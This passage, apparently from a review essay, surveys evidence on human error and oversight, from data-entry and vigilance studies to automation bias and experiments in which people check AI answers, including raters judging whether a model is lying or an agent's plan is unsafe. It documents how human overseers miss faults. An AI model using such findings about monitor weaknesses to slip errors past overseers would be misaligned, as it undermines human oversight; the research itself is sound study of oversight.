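| Dioro, Mali | 2.12% | 44.2% | 33 |

The error rate at the worst site was more than 140 times the rate at the best, although all four used the same forms and software. The last column suggests why. At the Gambian and Senegalese sites, errors came one or two at a time, as ordinary typing slips would. In Mali, an affected participant had more than 30. If errors there had been independent, nearly every participant would have had some, but more than half had none. Perhaps one clerk had skipped or misaligned whole sections of a form. Because of slow internet connections, staff in Mali at first had to enter data offline, but Shaffer and colleagues do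 not say that this caused the errors.

The average of 0.84 percent does not describe any of the four sites. The clustering of errors also affects how easily a check can find them. A reviewer who checked a few values for each participant in Mali would have had a good chance of finding a participant with 30 errors, but might easily have missed a single slip in The Gambia.

Shaffer and colleagues report a final error rate of zero after the corrections, which means that no differences remained between the two clerks' entries. If both clerks had misread a badly written 7 as a 1, the comparison would not have revealed the error.

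Mental work that takes a little more thought tends to have error rates of about 1 percent. Raymond Panko, who studies errors in spreadsheets, has compiled dozens of studies of tasks that are simple but not trivial. For example, people get about 1.5 percent of five-digit multiplications wrong. If each formula in a spreadsheet has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, a spreadsheet with 100 formulas has a 63 percent chance of containing a mistake.

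### Whether a person has an error rate

The gap between the malaria sites illustrates the main objection to human error probabilities. Safety researchers such as Erik Hollnagel and Sidney Dekker argue that errors come from situations, including people's tools, workload and knowledge at the time, so it makes little sense to assign a person a failure rate as one would a valve. Often an action looks like an error only to someone who knows the outcome. On this view, counting errors distracts from the more useful question of why an action seemed reasonable to the person who took it.

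Other data support the first part of this argument. In a simulator study that Xing and colleagues describe, eight pairs of reactor operators used both paper and computerised procedures. In a loss-of-coolant accident, they averaged 18.75 errors with paper and four with the computer. In an accident with a broken steam generator tube, they averaged about 13 with either. The same operators, using the same type of procedure, made errors at different rates in the two accidents.

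One practitioner's reply is *Is THERP Still Relevant after 60 Years?*, a talk in which Julius (2022), a nuclear risk consultant, defends the method as a structured way to identify critical tasks and what could go wrong with them. Julius accepts that THERP has no model of how people think and that data are missing for some kinds of work, but counts it as a strength that its error probabilities do not depend on context. Critics complain about much the same thing.

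Swain and Guttmann attributed most errors to the situation, and they gave their nominal values for tasks under stated conditions, not for types of person. A count from German plants, such as three skipped steps in 3,067, remains a fact whether or not the skipped steps are called errors. The examination results show that a prediction can be useful when the conditions resemble those the method was built for.

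The objection is much stronger when people use a rate in a setting very different from the one it came from. Ritterson and Casagrande assessed the risk of accidents in laboratories that study dangerous viruses in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* (2017). They concluded that human error was the largest part of that risk, but found only one source of error measurements taken in biological laboratories, a study of bites to veterinary technicians. They had to borrow most of their rates from nuclear power and aerospace. Because of gaps like this, they could say which experiments were riskier, but not how risky any of them was. *Questioning Human Error Probabilities in Railways* (Feldmann, Hammerl and Schwartz, 2008) reports that railway risk analyses had included human error probabilities in only a very rudimentary way.

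In a concession that matters for oversight, Julius notes that THERP itself describes its curve for how quickly a crew reaches a diagnosis as "wildly speculative". SPAR-H's value of 0.01 comes from that curve. Data collected by Xing and colleagues give the value some independent support, but mostly for trained operators who have enough time and are working on problems they have been taught to recognise.

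### Errors made and errors left uncorrected

If people make an error in every few hundred or thousand actions, it may seem surprising that they can drive or fly at all. *Humans are very reliable agents*, a 2022 blog post by alyssavance, uses traffic deaths to measure how reliable drivers are. Americans drive about 100 million miles for each traffic death. At a guess of 100 decisions per mile, that is one death per ten billion decisions.

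The driving figure measures how rarely an error becomes a fatal crash. If drivers got one decision in 1,000 wrong, the handbook rate for a simple action, they would make an error every ten miles and ten million errors for every death. One reader of the post made a similar point, replying that drivers can correct most wrong decisions with another decision.

A driver who drifts towards the next lane sees it happening and can steer back. If each glance at the road gave an independent 90 percent chance of noticing the drift, seven glances would leave one drift in ten million uncorrected. Real glances are not independent, because a driver who is asleep or drunk may miss all seven. Wide lanes, crash barriers and other people's reactions also prevent many deaths, and most slips would have done no harm anyway. The same applies to pilots, who have instruments, a colleague and usually some time before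 a mistake becomes dangerous.

Someone who approves a machine's outputs has far fewer chances than a driver to recover from a mistake. A reviewer may look at each output only once, and a wrong approval often leaves no visible sign of the error. The safety record of drivers is therefore poor evidence of how many faults a reviewer will catch.

Any comparison of error rates has to specify whether it counts errors before or after correction. Gilbert and colleagues never averaged the two kinds of rate in the NRC's 1990 data bank. The German plant records mix them, because nobody knows how many errors staff corrected without reporting them.

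### How often people catch errors

Counts of corrected errors are much smaller than counts of errors made. Xing and colleagues describe recovery modelling as underdeveloped, and their table on it has only a few examples.

In one study, Massaiu and Holmgren watched five American crews work through three difficult emergencies in a simulator in Norway. The crews made 65 errors and corrected only 13. The breakdown by type, which accounts for 12 of the 13 corrections, shows that some kinds of error were much harder to correct than others.

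| Type of error | Made | Corrected | Share corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 5 | 2 | 40% |
| Carrying out an action | 18 | 5 | 28% |
| Making a decision | 25 | 4 | 16% |
| Understanding the situation | 17 | 1 | 6% |

These crews corrected about a fifth of their errors, whereas the handbook's estimate is that a checker with a written list will catch nine in ten. The comparison is partly unfair to the handbook, because its figure is for routine checks of plainly visible errors, and the crews were handling hard emergencies with nobody assigned only to check. But the crews were worst at correcting errors of understanding and decision, which are the kind an overseer of a complex system has to find.

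Another study recorded how often 48 people corrected their own errors while operating a simulated plant through a computer screen. They corrected 93 percent of the errors where they opened the wrong screen, 50 percent of those where they chose the wrong device, and about 5 percent of those where they forgot to select an operation. A wrong screen is obvious at once, but nothing appears when someone forgets a step. The handbook's rates make little or no allowance for people catching their own errors, which seems too pessimistic for wrong screens and about right for forgotten steps.

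Formal checks after maintenance did better than the emergency crews but worse than the handbook's figure. In a review of 17 maintenance failures at nuclear plants, scheduled tests had detected nine, or 53 percent.

Perhaps the closest thing to a direct test of a checker is a 1999 experiment in which Panko gave 60 students a spreadsheet with eight planted errors and told them to look for mistakes. Working alone, the students found 63 percent of the errors. They then worked in groups of three and found 83 percent. Three independent checkers who each caught 63 percent would together have caught 95 percent. The groups never found an error that all three members had missed alone. As in Harris and Chaney's factory study, some errors seem to have been hard for everyone to find.

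None of these studies tests the exact situation in the handbook, in which a trained colleague checks routine work against a list. The figure of one in ten for that job may be right, but it is still a judgement. The levels of dependence are also judgements, although the results from the spreadsheet groups confirm that treating checkers as independent is too optimistic. The values for simple actions are better supported, by thousands of recorded opportunities for error.

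The difference affects how often a machine must err before an overseer reduces the total number of errors. An overseer who catches 90 percent of faults and spoils one correct output in 1,000 improves on any machine that errs more than about once in 900 outputs. If the overseer caught 63 percent of faults, as Panko's students did, the threshold would be about once in 630. If the overseer caught only five in 42, as the emergency crews did with errors of understanding and decision, it would be about once in 120.

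## Laboratory experiments on watching for rare faults

People miss a larger share of faults as a watch goes on, when faults are rare, when they have other work to do, and when a machine that usually warns them fails to do so. Psychologists have studied these effects since the 1940s, and the results make it hard to treat a supervisor's detection rate as constant.

Someone watching for a fault has no prompt to act, unlike a technician opening a valve, who has a written step to follow and can usually see the result. For nearly the whole watch, the right thing to do is nothing. A person who has stopped paying attention also does nothing, so neither the watcher nor a supervisor can easily tell the difference until a fault occurs.

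### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. They were well trained and had good reason to try hard, but they missed more submarines the longer they watched, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a US National Academies book on tank crews. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate.

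Mackworth built a mock clock whose pointer moved one step a second around a blank white face and occasionally skipped a step. Volunteers had to report the skips. Accounts differ on whether there were 12 skips in 20 minutes or in 30, but at most about one move in 100 was a skip. Mackworth reported in 1948 that detection accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour and then more slowly for the rest of a two-hour watch. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

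Shalev recounts in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* that a half-hour break after the first half hour fully restored performance. Volunteers who also had to wait for a telephone call while they watched did worse overall, but they improved sharply when a message after an hour encouraged them to try harder. Others watched a second display on which an aircraft entered a supposed danger zone. Mackworth had warned them to expect more signals there, but the warning made no difference.

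The telephone message may have helped mainly by breaking the monotony, rather than by raising people's motivation. In *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of research, Klein and Feltmate (2025) report that urging people to pay attention had no effect in Mackworth's work, while an interruption or feedback on their performance could reduce or remove the decline.

Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, pooled 37 studies of simple visual signals. Detection fell by about 10 percentage points on average, with half of the decline occurring within 15 minutes and almost all of it within 35. Losses were much larger when people had to follow a continuously moving object, such as a sweeping clock hand, and Teichner attributed the difference to tired eyes.

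Teichner sharply criticized the evidence. None of the studies met his original criteria, and few had properly measured how well people could detect the signal before the watch began. As a substitute, he used the highest detection rate in the first 30 minutes of each study. The highest of several noisy measurements is usually too high, so this choice tends to exaggerate the fall that follows. But many of the studies averaged their results over periods of 10 to 30 minutes, which hides any fall in the first few minutes. The figure of 10 points could therefore be too high or too low.

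### Seeing less or reporting less

People could report fewer signals late in a watch because they have become less able to tell signals from everything else, because they have raised their threshold for reporting one, or because they are not looking some of the time. The remedy depends on the cause, so a clearer display helps someone who cannot see the difference, but someone whose attention has lapsed needs a break.

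Psychologists have disagreed since 1963 about whether observers become less sensitive to signals during a long watch or only raise their threshold for reporting them. That year, Broadbent and Gregory found a higher threshold with no loss of sensitivity, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found a loss of sensitivity. In the 1970s Raja Parasuraman argued that both findings could be right, because sensitivity fell only when events came quickly and the observer had to compare each one with a remembered standard. A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues covered 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found losses of sensitivity in a much wider range of tasks. The average loss was about 0.7 standard deviations.

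Some of that loss may come from the way researchers calculate sensitivity. Suppose an observer catches 80 percent of signals and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of non-signals, then becomes more cautious but no less sensitive. If false alarms fall to 0.1 percent, hits fall to 53 percent. A researcher who shows only 50 non-signals in each period will often count no false alarms in either, so the fall in hits will look like a loss of sensitivity.

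Thomson and colleagues tested this idea by asking people whether each word in a series named a four-legged animal. For one group they included some animals without four legs, which were more likely to fool people and so produced enough false alarms to measure. Comparing responses to the targets and these lures, they found that people became more cautious over time but no less sensitive. Klein and Feltmate think Thomson and colleagues ignored large parts of the literature, and that it would be wrong to dismiss losses of sensitivity in every case. But they accept that low false alarm rates and lapses can both produce an apparent loss. In *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) note that one recent analysis found all three causes, but that later studies using the same method confirmed only the higher threshold and the lapses.

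The threshold may rise partly because people learn how rare the signals are. Teichner complained that volunteers usually practised with signals that came much more often than in the real test. They would then start the watch expecting too many signals, and report fewer as they learned the true rate. Klein and Feltmate cite an analysis of 30 studies that strongly supported this explanation. If the explanation is right, part of the vigilance decrement is the same thing as the prevalence effect.

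### Rare targets

Mackworth's signals disappeared within a second. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that radiologists and baggage screeners can look at an image for as long as they choose. People still miss rare targets under these conditions, and a badly timed blink cannot explain those misses.

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner gave volunteers a simplified version of baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7 percent of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent of the images did. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that trained radiologists and airport security officers also show this prevalence effect, in which people miss more targets when targets are rare.

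In other experiments, untrained people missed 40 percent or more of targets when at most one image in ten contained one, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Targets are much rarer in real searches. Screening finds three or four cancers in every 1,000 women in North America, and *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts the rate in airport baggage checks well below 1 percent as well.

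Most of the evidence suggests that people raise their threshold for reporting a target when targets are rare. In 1969 Baddeley and Colquhoun varied the share of displays with a target from 2 to 36 percent, and people made more hits and more false alarms as targets became more common. A loss of sensitivity at low rates would have reduced the hits but not the false alarms. Some misses are also slips of the hand, because someone who has pressed "no" a hundred times in a row may press it again before they have finished looking.

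*Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* (2026) lists giving up the search too soon as another possible cause, alongside the cautious threshold. In *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, people looking for two kinds of target at once missed the rarer kind more often and took longer to find it. Tiredness and early stopping should have affected both kinds, so they cannot be the whole explanation. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for moving displays.

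Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven remedies for the effect, including making people slow down and having two people search together. The only one that helped was interrupting the ordinary work with short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether each answer was right. When the ordinary work resumed, people found more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms. A lower threshold for reporting targets would produce this pattern, so the bursts did not make people better at telling a target from a harmless object. In the breast screening comparison, inserting extra test images did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each case. Organisations that plant test faults in live work face the same difficulty.

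### A machine that usually works

Participants in Mackworth's and Wolfe's experiments had no help, but in 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh gave people a machine to rely on. Forty volunteers each spent four half-hour sessions on a simple flight simulation. They kept a marker on target by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine monitored the gauges for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the volunteers were supposed to catch.

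The routine's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and varied for others. After about 20 minutes, the volunteers whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures. Parasuraman and his colleagues took this as the first experimental evidence that automation complacency harms performance. When volunteers only had to watch the gauges, however, they caught the failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability varied.

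A later version of the experiment moved the gauges from the corner of the screen to the middle, in case people had missed failures only because they were not looking at the corner. The routine dealt with a constant 87.5 percent of malfunctions for six people and alternated between 87.5 and 56.25 percent for another six, until the experimenters switched it off for the last 20 minutes. The people with the constant routine were again poor at noticing its failures.

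People became complacent even with a routine that missed one malfunction in eight, which would make it unusable in a real cockpit. Complacency also required other tasks that competed for their attention. Someone with three tasks, one of them automated fairly reliably, has good reason to spend their time on the other two. Drops in reliability remind them to check the automated task again, but they get no such reminder when its reliability is steady.

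An overseer who only watches might therefore do much better than one who watches while doing other work. But the single-task sessions were short, and Mackworth's volunteers also had only one task.

### Following a wrong instruction

People who oversee a machine can also make mistakes by trusting its output. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compares people who did a simulated flight task with a computer aid to people who did it without one. Skitka gives the details in *Automation*, a report to NASA.

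Eighty students each flew eight trials of a little over eight minutes. They followed a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button when the aircraft passed certain points on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge went into the red. There were 100 of these events. Half of the students had an aid that announced the events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction for six others. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

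| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the six events that the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of six | 3.92 (65%) | – |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Skitka reports in the discussion that students with the aid caught 65 percent of the unannounced events, but their average of 2.44 misses out of six implies 59 percent. The 3 percent miss rate for students without the aid is also slightly too low, because any response to these events counted as noticing, even a wrong one. The same rule applied to both groups, so it does not explain the gap between them.

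Over all 100 events, the students with the aid did better than those without it, because it helped them on the 88 events when it was right. The published abstract's statement that people without the aid outperformed those with it is true of the six unannounced events but not of all 100. Students working with the aid were right on 88.7 events out of 100, so they added almost nothing to the aid's own score of 88, even though they had perfect instruments in front of them.

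The students underestimated how many events the aid announced, so overconfidence in it does not seem to explain their errors. They guessed about 81 percent, when the true figure was 94 percent. Those who thought it gave more wrong instructions followed fewer of them, with a correlation of −0.44. (Skitka draws the opposite conclusion from these correlations, but the negative sign supports the reading given here.) Students who felt the aid had taken responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds.

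Skitka then tested whether a second person would help, using 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. In each pair, one student flew and pressed the buttons while the other helped watch the instruments and did multiplication problems to simulate a co-pilot's other duties. On average the crews missed 1.85 of six unannounced events, or 31 percent, and pairs did no better than individuals. If two people had each missed 31 percent independently, together they would have missed about 10 percent.

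In the handbook's model, this looks like almost complete dependence. The multiplication problems may have kept the co-pilots too busy to watch properly, although real co-pilots are busy too.

Telling students that they must verify all of the aid's output had no significant effect, and neither did the word "Verify" beside each of its instructions. Students who had the two kinds of error explained to them beforehand followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those with ordinary training. The explanation did not reduce the number of unannounced events they missed.

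In 1998, Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that professional pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits also made both kinds of error. Making the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but those who said they already felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. This feeling may depend on the pilot's character rather than on anything an employer could do. Some pilots also remembered seeing readings that had not been there but would have justified their decision.

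### Bainbridge's ironies

A designer who thinks people are unreliable will automate as much as possible and leave operators the tasks that are too hard to automate. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argues that operators must then watch the automatic system and take over when it fails, and that automation makes them worse at both.

Taking over from an automated system requires skill at the controls, which fades without practice. Experienced process operators bring a plant to a new setting smoothly with a few actions, while beginners overshoot and correct, making the output swing back and forth. An expert who has spent years watching may now control the plant like a beginner. People take over when something has already gone wrong, and the job then needs more skill than usual.

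Diagnosing the fault requires knowledge, which people also lose if they never use it. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time relied on operators who had learned their skills by running them manually, and that the next generation would not have those skills. Operators also need to know what the plant has been doing. Those who ran plants by hand would sometimes come in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for this, but someone who has to take over suddenly can't.

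In Teichner's pooled studies, people kept most of their initial detection rate as the watch went on. This does not fully support Bainbridge's claim, based on Mackworth, that nobody can keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Bainbridge also argued that monitoring can be "an impossible task" even for an operator who is not tired. If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator cannot check those decisions as they happen. The operator can only judge whether the results seem acceptable, and may lack the judgement for that too.

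The usual fixes have their own problems. An alarm can detect rare faults, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Operators who have to write down readings can copy the numbers without taking them in. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is too large to control, so Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". She warned against making the computer fail on purpose to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. In one study she cites, people with a computer aid still made all the decisions themselves, and checking the computer only added to their work.

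Bainbridge recommended letting operators run the plant by hand briefly each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impossible. She also recommended shutting a process down automatically wherever that is simple and cheap. The most successful automatic systems, which rarely need an operator to step in, may require the most spending on operator training.

Strauch (2017), a retired US accident investigator, concluded in *Ironies of Automation* that these problems were still unresolved more than three decades later. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) apply the argument to their own profession in *The ironies of 'human factors'*. They suggest that the usual remedies for human error, such as training, procedures and better design, can also worsen the problem they are meant to solve.

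### Does more automation make failures harder to handle?

Bainbridge's paper is an argument with hardly any measurements. Its main prediction is that the more a machine normally does for people, the worse they will cope when it fails. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues tested this in 2014 with a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. More automation improved performance while the automation worked and worsened performance when it failed. The harm was most likely once the machine went beyond interpreting information to choosing what to do.

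That boundary matters for oversight because an overseer who approves a machine's decisions is already past it. But in 2020 Jamieson and Skraaning did not find the trade-off among licensed operators in realistic nuclear plant simulations, and they questioned whether results from simpler laboratory tasks apply to complex work. Operators who understand the plant and practise for failures may keep enough skill to avoid the effect, which would fit Bainbridge's advice about training.

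### From the laboratory to the workplace

Students pressing buttons for an hour in a laboratory are in a very different situation from engineers in a control room. They get little practice, have nothing to lose by missing a signal, and often look for something no real job would require. Teichner, who had been a subject in such experiments, suspected that volunteers cared less with every session.

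Vigilance may also hold up better in complicated work. In the 1960s Jack Adams and colleagues had people watch displays with six to 36 sources, any of which could produce a signal at any moment. Their report, *Experimental Studies of Human Vigilance*, describes little or no decline in performance over watches of two and a half to three hours. The volunteers still missed many signals, so the results give reason to expect a steadier detection rate, but not a high one. In another experiment, however, people watched three displays at once and their performance fell from the first signal.

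Training may explain some of these differences. In one study, people practised a detection task for several hundred trials until it became automatic, then performed it steadily for the whole watch. Such practice should help an overseer whose machine always fails in the same way, but it is less likely to help one who has to recognise a new kind of fault.

Klein and Feltmate describe a conflict between control and realism that affects the whole field. To measure sensitivity, researchers need plenty of false alarms, so they use faint signals or ask people how confident they are after every event. Both methods make the task less like a real watch. A long watch for very rare events is realistic, but it produces too little data to show why people miss them.

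Some artificial features of laboratory tests make the results look too good. The early vigilance curves that Klein and Feltmate reproduce come from tests with about 30 signals an hour, whereas an overseer of a reliable machine might see one serious fault a month. Volunteers also know that the experimenter has planned something for them to find, while an overseer may reasonably expect to find nothing. Performance varies even in easy tests. *Quantifying the Transition from Unconscious to Conscious Detection of Temporal Patterns* reports a 2024 version of the clock test in which 44 people caught an average of 78 percent of the irregular movements and only three made no mistakes.

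The size of any one effect may not carry over to a particular job, but the direction of the prevalence effect is more likely to. It has appeared with simple displays, with simulated baggage and among trained professionals, and factory inspectors also caught a smaller share of defects when defects were rare.

### A detection rate that depends on the machine

The break-even calculation for oversight used a fixed detection rate of 0.9 and a fixed rate of false overrides. If overseers raise their threshold for overriding as faults become rarer, both rates fall.

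An overseer makes the fewest total errors by rejecting an output only when the evidence favours a fault by more than (1 − e)/e to one, where e is the machine's fault rate. This threshold is 9 to one when one output in 10 is faulty, and 999 to one when one in 1,000 is. The table shows the results for an overseer with a sensitivity (d′) of 3 who checks 100,000 outputs, assuming as before that every correct output the overseer rejects ends up wrong.

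| Fault rate | Machine's faults | Share caught | Faults missed | Correct outputs spoiled | Final errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 78% | 2,210 | 1,150 | 3,360 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 49% | 513 | 120 | 633 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 21% | 79 | 7 | 86 |

With fixed rates, checking a machine that errs once in 1,000 outputs raised the number of errors from 100 to 110. An overseer who adapts to the odds lowers it to 86. Such an overseer never increases the number of errors, but catches a smaller share of the machine's faults as it improves. At a fault rate of one in 10,000, they would catch only about 6 percent.

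The overseer in this example is neither tired nor careless, but misses most faults because the rule gives equal weight to a missed fault and a spoiled output. If the overseer instead gives a miss ten times the weight, the share of faults caught at a fault rate of one in 100 rises from 49 to 77 percent, but false overrides also increase.

Real people seem to adapt only partly. At the miss rates that Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner measured, people searching 10,000 images would miss 350 of 5,000 targets when targets are common, and 30 of 100 when they are rare. The number of targets falls by a factor of 50, but the number missed falls by a factor of only about 12. People would therefore still miss fewer faults with a more reliable machine, but the drop would be smaller than if their detection rate stayed fixed.

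The rarity of faults is only one of the conditions that an estimate has to match. Skitka's students missed 3 percent of events when they worked without the aid, but those who had the aid missed 41 percent of the events it failed to announce. An organisation that used the first figure to predict the second would have greatly underestimated the misses.

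## Experiments with people checking the output of AI

In recent experiments, people shown wrong answers from an AI system usually caught between a fifth and two-thirds of them. That is well below the handbook's estimate of nine in ten for a checker with a written list. But few of these experiments test checking alone, and nearly all contain far more errors than a working system would produce.

In most experiments on people checking AI output, researchers choose cases with known answers, show people an AI's answer to each, and record what the people decide. The most useful studies report people's accuracy separately for the cases the AI got right and the cases it got wrong.

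### Telling wrong answers from right ones

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue for using signal detection theory to separate an overseer's sensitivity from their threshold, as psychologists do in studies of vigilance. They extend the idea to unfair outputs, where someone must choose a standard of fairness before anyone can count hits and false alarms. The paper is theoretical, but others have begun to use the method. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) applies it to AI that recommends an answer and AI that helps an analyst test hypotheses, and finds that overall performance is similar but the patterns of error differ.

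*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest set of measurements, from ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin lesions, spotting deepfake videos and predicting whether a defendant would be rearrested. The AI was right 77 percent of the time.

People's own first answer conflicted with the AI's in about a third of cases. They usually stuck to their answer, and did so only slightly more often when the AI was wrong (80 percent of the time) than when it was right (66 percent). Those rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.4, compared with 2.5 for the imaginary overseer used earlier to introduce the measure.

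Berger and colleagues propose that a person and the AI should judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer is used. If they disagree, a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer either, breaks the tie. This method scored 4.45 percentage points higher on average than giving people the AI's advice. The table converts the reported rates into results for 100 typical cases, assuming that nobody who starts out agreeing with the AI changes their mind.

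| | AI's 23 errors: caught | AI's 77 correct answers: spoiled | Final errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 0 | 0 | 23 |
| Person with the AI's advice | 10 | 14 | 27 |
| Second person breaks ties | 6 | 6 | 23 |

The rates are rounded averages over very different tasks, and in some of the datasets people with advice did better than the AI. Still, an overseer who catches 10 of 23 errors and makes 14 of 77 correct answers wrong improves a system's results only if the system is wrong more than about 28 percent of the time.

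The tie-breakers were hardly better at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. They rejected 47 percent of the wrong answers and 29 percent of the right ones, a d′ of about 0.5. They did better overall because they sided with the AI more often, and the AI was usually right. This is better for an organisation that wants the most correct decisions but worse for one that employs people to catch the AI's errors, because accuracy on the cases the AI got wrong was about 12 points lower than with ordinary advice. Berger and colleagues built their tie-breaking system by recombining answers that people had already given alone, so nobody in their data worked this way. The system would need a second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases.

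### Assistance that spreads the model's errors

If people and AI make different mistakes, each could correct the other's. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measured how far this holds on tasks that resemble oversight, such as deciding whether a model is lying, whether an agent's plan is dangerous or whether a factual claim is correct. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 paid online raters on 3,957 items, and took the most common answer among three raters as the human answer.

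Working alone, the raters were right on 62.5 percent of items and Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, was right on 65.3 percent. On 12.7 percent of all items, the raters were right and Sonnet was wrong. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would therefore score 78.0 percent.

The raters and Sonnet were both wrong on 22 percent of items, compared with the 13 percent expected if their errors were independent. Errors were more strongly correlated between Sonnet and Google's Gemini (0.60) than between the raters and a model (0.41). A person is therefore a more independent check on a model than another model is, at least when the person works alone.

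Shi and colleagues then gave raters two kinds of help. In one, Sonnet offered up to three candidate answers in random order, each with a short reason. In the other, Gemini split the task into parts, filled in the parts it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

| | Right overall | Right where the model was wrong | Change where the model was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided, compared with Sonnet | 62.5% | 36.7% | – |
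| With Sonnet's candidate answers | 61.7% | 20.6% | +7.3 points |
| Unaided, compared with Gemini | 62.5% | 36.2% | – |
| With Gemini's subtasks | 64.5% | 21.8% | +11.5 points |

Overall accuracy barely changed when raters saw Sonnet's candidate answers, but they made about two-fifths fewer useful corrections. Sonnet got about 35 of every 100 items wrong. Unaided raters answered 13 of those correctly, while raters who saw its candidate answers got seven right.

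Offering raters a correct alternative helped little. On a set of tests for lying, when the answer Sonnet ranked first was wrong but another candidate was right, only 11 percent of the raters who picked a candidate picked the right one, even though they could not see the ranking. Gemini's method was supposed to leave the difficult parts to people, but on questions about different cultures it filled in 96 percent of the subtasks itself, so the raters mostly reviewed a finished answer.

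Unaided raters recognised 89.7 percent of the unsafe plans in one set of detailed plans for an agent. With help, they recognised only 81.2 percent (Sonnet) or 84.9 percent (Gemini), but they also made fewer mistakes about safe plans. This looks more like a change in the threshold for calling a plan unsafe than a loss of judgement, since an assistant that makes reviewers less suspicious in general would have the same effect.

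Shi and colleagues call their comparisons observational and do not claim that the help caused the drop. Each kind of help came from a different model, so the effect of the method cannot be separated from the effect of the model. Raters also did not always see the model answer that was scored. On two of the eight datasets, the scored model could search the web and the assistant could not. The drop is too large, and too similar for both kinds of help, to dismiss on these grounds, but a randomised trial in which raters see the exact answer being scored would provide much stronger evidence.

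Another approach is to leave people unaided and send them only the items on which the model seems likely to be wrong. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and ways of pairing models with raters. Even with the best rule for each combination, chosen after seeing the results, the average was 0.3 points below the better of the model alone and the raters alone. The model's confidence was a poor guide to its errors, and such a system would never send a person the wrong answers in which the model was confident.

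### Doctors and wrong advice

Trained professionals have more knowledge than online raters to help them spot a wrong answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology physicians 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with links to textbooks, guidelines and case reports, and could change their own answers.

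The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent with the model's advice. The advice helped them correct 110 wrong answers, but they also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. When a physician had the right answer and the model did not, the physician resisted the model's advice in 64.6 percent of cases.

The results behind that average differed widely depending on whether physicians judged that the cited sources supported the model's answer. When the model was wrong and no source seemed to support its answer, physicians kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. When at least one source seemed to support the wrong answer, they kept their own in only 8 of 23. Apparent support also made them more willing to accept good advice, which they took 77 percent of the time with it and 34 percent without it.

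These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign the supporting citations at random. A physician who was already starting to agree with the model's answer may have read its sources more generously. The 64.6 percent also excludes every case in which the physician and the model were both initially wrong, so it overstates the share of the model's errors that physicians would catch.

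A study published in npj Digital Medicine in November 2026 gave 48 physicians an AI that classified heart sounds, then lowered its reliability in steps from 90 percent to 60, 50 and finally zero. In *A human in the loop is not a control*, a commentary on the study, Neely (2026) reports that the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81 percent to about 58. In the last stage every answer from the AI was wrong, so physicians could be right only by rejecting it, and 58 percent is in effect the rate at which they caught its errors.

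Only six physicians (12.5 percent) volunteered that the AI had got worse, and only 18 said so when asked directly. An overseer may therefore catch some individual errors but fail to report that the system has broken down, which is arguably more valuable to report. The decline was much more abrupt than most real failures, and 38 percent of the physicians were still in training. The researchers had also deliberately mismatched the sounds and visual cues in the last stage, which may have made those cases harder to judge even without bad advice.

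Experienced people are also misled by wrong AI output, though less than inexperienced people. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an older study by Dratsch and colleagues in which very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 percent of mammograms correctly when a supposed AI was right and 45.5 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 percent.

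### When people think a grade came from AI

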